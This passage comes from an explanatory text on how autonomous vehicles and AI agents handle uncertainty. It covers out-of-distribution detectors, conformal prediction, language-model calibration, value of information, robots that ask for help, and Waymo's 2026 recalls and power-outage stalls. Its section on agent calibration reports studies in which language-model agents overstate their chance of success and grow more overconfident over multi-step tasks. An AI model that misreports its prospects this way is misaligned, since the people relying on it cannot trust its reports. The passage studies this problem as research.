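Later work suggested that the result was less specific to ensembles. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to recordings from real self-driving cars, training on data from Moscow in dry weather and testing on data from other cities and from rain and snow. Ensembles predicted other vehicles' movements better than single networks did, but errors were still larger in the unfamiliar conditions. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single, larger image classifiers of similar accuracy. The larger networks were about as good at detecting unfamiliar images, and greater diversity within an ensemble did not meaningfully help. Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is still a reason for caution, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that the situation is familiar.

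### Inputs unlike the training data

An *out-of-distribution input* is an observation unlike those a learned component was trained on. Detectors for such inputs measure how unusual the observation is, regardless of what the component predicts.

Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a distance-based detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their software runs the training images through the network and records the internal features z that each one produces. It computes the mean features μ of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new image it calculates

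D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for the nearest class. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training images vary little. The engineer sets a threshold, often one that 95% of ordinary test images stay below, and the detector flags anything further away.

The distance depends on features that the network learned for another task. A network that separates road from pavement may discard the texture that distinguishes standing water from wet tarmac, which would place a flooded road close to an average dry one. The distance also measures how unusual an input is rather than how dangerous it is, so the detector may flag a bus in new colours but pass an ordinary-looking puddle above a blocked drain. When the input looks normal, the detector misses both a wrong model and chance variation.

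A density-based detector fits a model that assigns a probability density to each possible image, and it flags images with low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports a serious fault in this method. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new images of animals and vehicles.

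The geometry of high-dimensional data helps to explain how this can happen. If 1,000 independent variables each follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, their joint density is highest where they all equal zero. Yet nearly every sample lies about √1,000, or 32, units from that point. The most probable image is therefore unlike a typical one, and a model trained on busy streets could give a higher score to a smooth brown sheet of water.

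Better engineering cannot remove this problem entirely. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Any useful detector has to accept most ordinary images, and some new situation could produce only images that the detector accepts.

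Fang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a detector that learns only from ordinary examples cannot approach the best possible error rate as the examples accumulate if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap and nothing else restricts the problem. At the underpass, the same picture of brown water might come from an ordinary flood or from a collapsed road, and the best response depends on how often each will occur. The training pictures include no collapsed roads, so they are the same whether such roads will account for one future case in ten thousand or one in two. No learner can come close to the best possible error rate in both futures.

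Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is possible under narrower conditions, for example when the two kinds of input do not overlap and only a limited range of distributions can occur. In practice, engineers narrow the problem by listing the unfamiliar conditions that concern them, such as smoke or standing water, and testing the detector on those. Good results on these tests are little evidence of how the detector will handle conditions missing from the list.

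### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single prediction with a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any existing predictor:

1. Set aside n past cases that the predictor did not learn from.
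2. Give each case a score for how poorly the prediction fitted the outcome, such as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the score q at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new case, include every outcome whose score is at most q.

The resulting set C(X) for a new observation X with true outcome Y satisfies

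P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof's only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, which means that the n past cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Apart from ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, so it falls at or below q with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the sets are then large.

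The guarantee can hold even if the procedure misses every deep flood. Suppose the operator has 999 past floods, five of them deep, and chooses an error rate of 1%. The threshold is then the 990th smallest score. If the classifier gave deep water a very low probability in all five deep cases, their scores are the five largest and do not affect the threshold. The set for tonight will probably contain only "shallow". A procedure that always outputs "shallow" would meet the 99% requirement, because it would be right 99.5% of the time.

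This is because the coverage is *marginal*, which means it holds on average over all cases but not necessarily for deep floods or for this underpass. Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) show in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no method can give useful guarantees for every individual situation without further assumptions about the data.

The operator could calculate a separate threshold from deep floods alone. With five deep floods, step 3 requires the sixth smallest score, which does not exist, so the procedure must include "deep" every time. A finite threshold at the 99% level requires at least 99 deep floods, or about 20,000 recorded floods if one in 200 is deep.

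Exchangeability can also fail, for example after a change to the drains or when an adversary chooses the next case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate after every outcome. This rate falls after a miss, which makes later prediction sets larger, and rises slightly after a success. The long-run share of misses then approaches the target even if the data keep changing. But the method lowers the rate only after a miss, and at the underpass each miss could mean losing 1,000 minutes.

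Conformal prediction also cannot include an outcome that nobody listed, so it cannot detect unawareness. If a set contains both "shallow" and "deep", a robot cannot tell from the set alone whether chance or missing knowledge made it so large, but the robot can still treat such a set as a reason to ask for help.

### Confidence in language models

A dispatcher might use an agent built on a language model to read road reports and plan delivery rounds. The dispatcher can estimate the model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, prompting it to output a confidence level, or sampling several answers and comparing them.

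*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studies the internal probabilities of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained the model to predict whether it could answer a question before proposing an answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They judged their own answers better after seeing several of their other attempts. The trained predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions, which are common in an agent's work, but were less well calibrated on them.

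Further training can also damage calibration. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before it was trained as an assistant, but matched it less well afterwards. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models were overconfident when they wrote their confidence as a percentage, mostly giving figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

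*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that samples several answers from a model, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean that the underpass is open and three mean that it is closed, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. The method detects answers that vary arbitrarily but misses consistent errors, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the model has read an outdated notice, all ten answers may wrongly be "open", and the entropy is then zero.

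Agents that work through many steps are harder to calibrate because small risks accumulate and the steps are rarely independent. For example, a delivery agent that wrongly notes that an underpass is open will plan every later delivery around that error.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better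 than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Instructing the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

A separate model can correct some of this. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple predictor on features of an agent's whole record of work, and it was better calibrated than existing methods on eight benchmarks. The predictor depends on past records, so it may fail when the tasks change. Models released since these experiments could produce different figures. But the older finding about multiple-choice questions does not justify trusting an agent's estimate that a long task will succeed.

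### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose the operator can establish only that the probability of deep water is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected loss from crossing is then between 1 and 50 minutes, while the detour still adds 10 minutes.

| Plan | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Take the detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

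The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose largest expected loss is smallest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave this rule an axiomatic basis for sets of probabilities. *Minimax regret* compares each plan's expected loss with that of the best plan for the same probability, and chooses the plan whose largest difference is smallest. Crossing's expected loss is 40 minutes more than the detour's at 5%, but 9 minutes less at 0.1%. Both rules favour the detour.

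The two rules differ if the range is narrower, such as 0.1% to 1.5%. The expected loss from crossing can then reach 15 minutes, so the worst-case rule still selects the detour. But the largest regret is 5 minutes for crossing and 9 for the detour, so minimax regret selects crossing. With these two plans, minimax regret selects crossing whenever the midpoint of the range is below 1%, while the worst-case rule depends only on the upper end.

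A drawback of minimax regret is that a plan the vehicle rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the city opens a relief lane in severe rain, and using it would delay the vehicle by 2 minutes if the probability of deep water is 1.5% but by 30 minutes if it is 0.1%. The largest regrets become 13 minutes for crossing, 9 for the detour and 29 for the relief lane. The vehicle now takes the detour, although it would have crossed if the relief lane had not existed.

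Someone could avoid both rules by choosing a single probability within the range. The arithmetic midpoint of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which gives an expected loss of 25.5 minutes and favours the detour. The geometric midpoint is about 0.7%, which gives about 7 minutes and favours crossing. The operator has no evidence for choosing one midpoint over the other, and using a single number hides that choice.

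Critics object that worst-case rules stop a system that knows little from acting. A vehicle new to a city might have no useful upper limit on the danger of any road. Every route then has a terrible worst case, and if the software treats standing still as harmless, the vehicle never leaves and never collects the experience that would narrow its estimates of the danger.

However, the planner should also count the losses from standing still. If the detour is closed and waiting for the water to fall takes 60 minutes, a vehicle following the worst-case rule with a range of 0.1% to 5% now crosses, because the expected loss at 5% is only 50 minutes. The range should also reflect evidence. General flood statistics may rule out a 90% chance of deep water even if nobody has studied this underpass. These two changes answer much of the objection, but they leave the decision heavily dependent on the upper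 limit. When the detour is open, the vehicle drives through the water if an engineer sets that limit at 0.9%, but goes round if it is set at 5%.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its vehicles several times in 2026 after they entered flooded or closed roads. Its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, help show whether the vehicles failed to detect these conditions or detected them and continued.

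NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo gives no cause in the report. The software may have assigned the danger too low a probability, or the planner may have given it too little weight. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might have added little, since the vehicle had already identified the water as a possible obstacle.

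In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that six vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on 11 and 19 April and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Another seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says the software in those seven prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which does not establish how many of them had detected it.

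Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the vehicle when it detected that it *might* be in one. Waymo finished the update on 29 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo said publicly that a vehicle may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances and continue driving (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), which does not establish whether the vehicles had recognised the closures.

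TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* recounts Waymo's report of the collision on 8 May that led to the recall over manually directed intersections. The vehicle detected an officer's signal to stop and stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer. The vehicle moved off when the intersection seemed clear and collided with another that emerged from behind a large obstacle. TecnoAndroid infers that the software kept no memory of the gesture. If so, the vehicle treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the order. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November, according to Claims Journal.

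An earlier school-bus case has a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Claims Journal reports that most of the later school-bus violations NHTSA is investigating happened after Waymo issued its remedy.

Unawareness may have played a part on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the officers were conducting a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan did not know about traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He thinks that driving software does not always interpret new situations correctly. That is plausible,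 but the Waymo could also have recognised the police car and responded wrongly.

We cannot tell from these reports how often the vehicles fail at closures, because the reports do not count the closures that vehicles handled correctly. Waymo itself wrote the accounts of the causes. The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes, but that average does not measure the risk at a closed lane.

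On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Its interim remedy for flooding had also restricted where and when the vehicles could drive, through weather controls and map changes. Such restrictions narrow the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system was designed to work, and keep vehicles away from many floods and closures that they would otherwise have to recognise themselves.

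## Looking, asking and waiting before acting

Weather limits and map changes keep vehicles away from some floods, but the delivery vehicle has already reached this one. It is still on dry road, so it can measure the water, call the dispatcher or wait. Each option takes time but may reduce the vehicle's ignorance before it enters the underpass.

### When a look is worth its cost

Suppose the vehicle can get an exact depth reading in 2 minutes. If the water is shallow, it then crosses and loses nothing more. If the water is deep, it takes the 10-minute detour. With a 0.5% probability of deep water, the expected loss is

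2 + 0.005 × 10 = 2.05 minutes,

against 5 minutes for crossing blind and 10 for taking the detour straight away.

The *value of information* is how much the expected loss falls if the system learns something before it decides. For an observation O and a choice of plans a, it is

VOI = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a) | O] ].

The first term is the expected loss of the best plan chosen without the observation. The second is the average expected loss when the vehicle chooses the best plan for each possible reading. For the exact depth reading, the value is 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 minutes, so the vehicle should spend up to 4.95 minutes on it. If the model is right, the value of a reading is never negative, because the vehicle could always ignore it.

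If the probability of deep water is p, the expected loss is 2 + 10p for looking first and 1,000p for crossing blind. The two are equal at p = 2/990, or about 0.2%, and below that crossing blind is better. Above 80%, the vehicle does better to turn round at once than to look. The reading is worth most, 9.9 minutes, when p is 1% and the two original plans have the same expected loss. It would be worth nothing if the detour were closed and the vehicle had to cross whatever the depth.

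Real sensors make mistakes. If the sensor misses one deep flood in ten and reports 5% of shallow floods as deep, the expected loss rises to 3.04 minutes: 2 for looking, 0.5 for the deep floods it misses and 0.54 for detours after a "deep" reading. If it missed half of the deep floods, the total would be 5.02 minutes, and the vehicle would do no better than if it crossed without looking.

If the look is exact, the operator also doesn't need to settle which probability is right. For probabilities from 0.1% to 5%, looking first has an expected loss of between 2.01 and 2.5 minutes. Its largest regret is about 1 minute, compared with 9 for the detour and 47.5 for crossing. When the vehicle had only two plans, the detour was best under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, but looking first is now best under both.

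A planner that uses a single probability lacks this protection, because an error that makes an action seem safe also makes checking seem like a waste of time. If it uses the 0.1% figure from nearby roads, the expected loss is 2.01 minutes for looking and 1 minute for crossing, so the vehicle crosses without looking. If the true figure is 5%, skipping the look adds an average of 47.5 minutes.

### Planning over beliefs

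The calculation so far allows one look followed by one decision. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, extends it to any sequence of actions and observations. The planner keeps a belief b over the possible states s and revises it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts how the state may have changed, and the factor in front raises the probability of states that make the observation likely. The planner then chooses the action that minimises the immediate expected loss plus the expected loss from the new belief onwards:

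V(b) = minₐ { E_b[loss(s, a)] + Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) }.

Looking needs no special treatment here. It is an action that costs 2 minutes, leaves the water as it was and changes the belief.

Planning several steps ahead can make an imprecise observation more useful. After a "deep" reading from the imperfect sensor, the probability of deep water is still only 8.3%, so most such readings are false alarms. If the vehicle can then spend 3 more minutes on an exact check, it avoids most of the unnecessary detours, and the expected loss of the whole plan drops from 3.04 to 2.71 minutes. Some actions are useful only as part of a sequence. Wiping mud off the camera lens reveals nothing about the depth, so a planner that evaluates one step at a time would never do it, even if the next picture would show the depth.

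Planning this way takes a lot of computation because the possible futures branch at every step. With four actions and ten possible readings, each step multiplies the number of futures by 40, and five steps produce about 100 million. The beliefs are also hard to tabulate in advance, since a belief over 1,000 states is a point in a space of 999 dimensions. Planners therefore plan only a few steps ahead and may miss an observation that would help later. They also need a model of how each sensor errs, and in the example above the value of looking depended heavily on that error rate.

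### Robots that ask for help

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that no sensor can settle what a person meant by an ambiguous instruction. The robot therefore has to ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe such a robot's environment as a POMDP but do not solve it. Their method, KnowNo, instead uses a simple rule for when to ask. In one example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

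1. A language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and some worked examples. It proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias in comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend on their length.
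3. Conformal prediction, with 400 example scenarios whose correct answers are known, sets a threshold for a success rate that the user has chosen. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the remaining options, or halts the robot if none is right.

In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave any correct step. The resulting threshold covers the whole task, so nobody has to divide a risk budget among its steps.

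They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a set level. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the simpler method to plan equally well in simulation. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

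| Experiment | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person had to stay close by. The designers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, and a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E whatever they were, KnowNo still met its 85% target for correct plans, but the help rate rose to 86%. A weak model therefore takes up more of the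 user's time, while the error rate stays at the level the user set.

### What the guarantee covers

The marginal guarantee covers the share of tasks completed and counts fetching the wrong drink and putting metal in a microwave as equal failures. It also assumes that the text describes the scene completely and that the robot can carry out any step it selects. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. The person must also answer correctly, which Ren and colleagues name as a limitation. At the underpass, a dispatcher using last week's flood map could send the vehicle into deep water.

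Changing the robot's behaviour can break the guarantee as well. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with groups of machines that adjust their safety margins to error bounds from conformal prediction. New margins change how the machines move, which can change the distribution of future errors, so the old bounds may no longer hold. To correct for this, the paper estimates the size of the change and adds an allowance for it.

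Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) designed a later method, *CoFineLLM*, to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. They observe that requiring a higher success rate lowers the threshold, which leaves more options in the set and can make the robot ask for help so often that it is hardly autonomous. Their training procedure recalculates the threshold as the model learns. It penalises the strongest wrong option for reaching the threshold, but only if the correct option has reached it too. In a simulated grid world, robots using the retrained model asked for help less often than those using models trained in other ways.

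Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can execute any step it picks. Their software samples several possible movements, predicts their results and describes them in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over methods without calibration. Separating questions from requests for correction saves effort because answering a question takes seconds, whereas guiding a robot's arm takes much longer and does not clarify an instruction.

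*INSIGHT* (2025) replaces conformal prediction with a separate network, trained to predict the need for help from how a robot model's uncertainty changes over time. The most reliable version learned from detailed labels. The paper treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline that does not suit long sequences of movement. However, INSIGHT lacks the stated error rate that KnowNo provides, which a survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), regards as the advance over an uncalibrated confidence threshold.

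None of these guarantees limits how long the person takes to answer.

### Waiting is also an action

Suppose the dispatcher knows the depth and replies after w minutes. Asking then has an expected loss of w + 0.05, which is lower than the loss from crossing blind only if w is below 4.95. If the vehicle waits in a traffic lane and each minute also delays other drivers by a total of two minutes, the limit drops to 1.65. The water may rise in the meantime, and traffic may close up behind the vehicle and cut off the detour. A planner that ignores these effects will wait too often and in bad places.

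In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith applies a similar point to the industry's levels of automation. A level 4 vehicle has to reach a reasonably safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 is the more appropriate label for a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not.

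### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and they wait until the advice arrives. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that the assistant gives advice and does not take over the driving.

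Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, gives the fullest account of the outage. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for the first few hours the vehicles handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some vehicles sat stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

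Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. According to The Voice of San Francisco, some vehicles stopped more than once, so several reports were wrong to describe this figure as more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. In over 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. On the same day its vehicles passed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

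The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that some stopped Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

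CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to a failure of the mobile network. Waymo's filing mentions no such failure and attributes them to the volume of requests. Waymo's explanation fits better with the evidence, because the vehicles drove normally for hours after the first signals failed and the large majority later drove on, although neither fact rules out local gaps in coverage.

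### A queue for help

On an ordinary day, vehicles need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, hundreds of them need help for the same reason within an hour. The following calculation, which uses illustrative figures rather than Waymo's, shows how quickly this can overwhelm a team of assistants.

Suppose 800 vehicles share ten assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer, so the team can answer ten a minute. If each vehicle asks once every 200 minutes, four requests arrive per minute. Under the usual assumptions of random arrivals and varying call lengths, fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. In a blackout, each moving vehicle asks once every 40 minutes. Demand starts at 20 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer. Vehicles in the queue send no further requests, so the number waiting, W, changes each minute by

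(800 − W)/40 − 10.

| Time since the blackout began | Vehicles waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 90 | about 9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | about 310 | about 31 minutes |
| Long run | 400 | 40 minutes |

In the long run, half the fleet stands still, even though each vehicle needs only one minute of an assistant's time every 40 minutes. The real result could be worse, because a stationary car blocks others. Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco jams that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants may need to free them in a particular order. He suspects that sorting and assigning requests poorly can add to the delays from a staff shortage.

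Doubling the team to 20 would only just match the initial demand. But the vehicles all need the same answer, so one person could mark the whole district as blacked out. If this removes three-quarters of the requests, demand falls to five a minute and the original ten assistants can cope. Each vehicle's software also needs the current waiting time. With a 31-minute queue, the delivery vehicle should take its 10-minute detour instead of calling the dispatcher, but it will join the queue if its software assumes an immediate reply.

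### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo made similar changes. It says that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces their requests. It describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it is adapting to its present scale. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives also described better staffing for major incidents and a system for ranking urgent problems. KQED reports that they gave no figures for the extra staff and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the vehicles' software. CBS News reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, which KQED puts at about 3,000 vehicles.

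Fewer confirmations shorten the queue but remove a check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant would have stopped a vehicle from making a mistake. Waymo concedes that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The figure of 7,000 passages does not resolve this either, because it does not separate the vehicles that asked first from those that did not.

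Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports much of this, because the first signals failed about five hours before the requests surged. But the rule that made a vehicle wait at the intersection was part of its design, so the two explanations overlap. In a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, Koopman said regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. In the same analysis, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff. By contrast, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over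 without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer.

California's AB 1777 requires operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but not the vehicles' own queue. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled vehicles could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December outage. The staff replied in their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that this was outside the scope of their review, and that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

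## Re-planning and keeping a safe way out

Looking, asking and waiting all take time before the delivery vehicle enters the underpass. The vehicle could instead start down the ramp and change its plan if the water turns out to be deep. This works only while the vehicle can still get out, so a system that relies on re-planning has to keep a safe way out.

### Four ways to respond to a change

Suppose the vehicle has four deliveries left when it finds the underpass flooded. Its software could re-plan or use one of three related methods.

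| Method | When the software or its designers work out the response | Response at the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| Re-planning | During the trip, from the current situation | Compute a new route and order for all four deliveries |
| Plan repair | During the trip, with as few changes as possible | Keep the order and replace only the road through the underpass |
| Contingency planning | Before the trip, as a branch of the plan | Follow the prepared branch "if the road is flooded, take the detour" |
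| Reactive control | At design time, as a fixed rule from sensor reading to action | Brake when water reaches the bumper |

Plan repair usually takes less computation than re-planning and disturbs fewer delivery times. But it may keep a delivery order that no longer makes sense, for example if the detour passes the last customer's door first. A contingency plan can be used immediately, but only for events that someone foresaw. Reactive control is the fastest method, but it does not plan ahead, so the vehicle may brake in a place it cannot leave.

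*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a set of slides by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, discusses robots whose wheels slip and whose instruments fail. It lists the drawbacks of re-planning as processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends, which are states from which no plan reaches the goal. The slides also give drawbacks for the alternatives, describing conservative plans as wasteful and plans with conditional branches as very difficult.

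### When to change the plan

The simplest trigger for a new plan is a failed precondition, a condition that an action needs to work. Crossing the underpass requires an open road, so the plan fails if the city closes the road. Another trigger is an unexpected observation, such as water at the bumper. Both triggers may come too late, because by then the plan has already gone wrong.

A risk limit can trigger a new plan before any step fails. If another van turns back and the estimated probability of deep water rises from 0.5% to 3%, the crossing exceeds a limit of 1%. Losing a fallback can also trigger a new plan. A *fallback* is a prepared plan meant to bring the system to an acceptably safe state when it drops the main plan. If a lorry pulls up behind the vehicle on the ramp, the crossing is as likely to succeed as before, but the vehicle can no longer reverse out. Software that checks only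 the main plan will miss this change.

Triggering re-planning too often also causes problems. *Towards probabilistic plan management* (Hiatt and Simmons, 2007) describes a system that estimates the probability that a conflict in the plan will occur during execution before deciding whether to re-plan. The system also limits how far ahead it looks. In simulation, this greatly reduced the time spent re-planning without unduly lowering the quality of the results.

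Frequent re-planning can also make a vehicle switch back and forth between plans. If the estimated probability of deep water varies between 0.9% and 1.1%, the expected loss from crossing varies between 9 and 11 minutes, so the better choice alternates between crossing and taking the 10-minute detour. The software can avoid this by switching only when the new plan is better by some margin, such as 2 minutes.

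### Planning as if nothing will go wrong

Planning for every possible outcome takes a lot of computation, though only one will happen. The vehicle may need less computation if it plans for one likely future, acts, and plans again if something else happens. The second plan can also be based on what has actually happened instead of a prediction.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) takes this idea to its extreme. The program removes all the probabilities from a problem and gives the simplified version to FF, a fast planner for problems in which every action has only one possible result. It follows FF's plan until an unexpected state occurs, then runs FF again from that state.

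The program has two ways to remove the probabilities. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so at the underpass it plans as if crossing always succeeds. The other version turns each outcome into a separate action that the planner may choose, such as "cross and get through" and "cross and stall". The planner then chooses "cross and get through" whenever crossing takes fewer steps than the detour, even if the probability of deep water is 90%.

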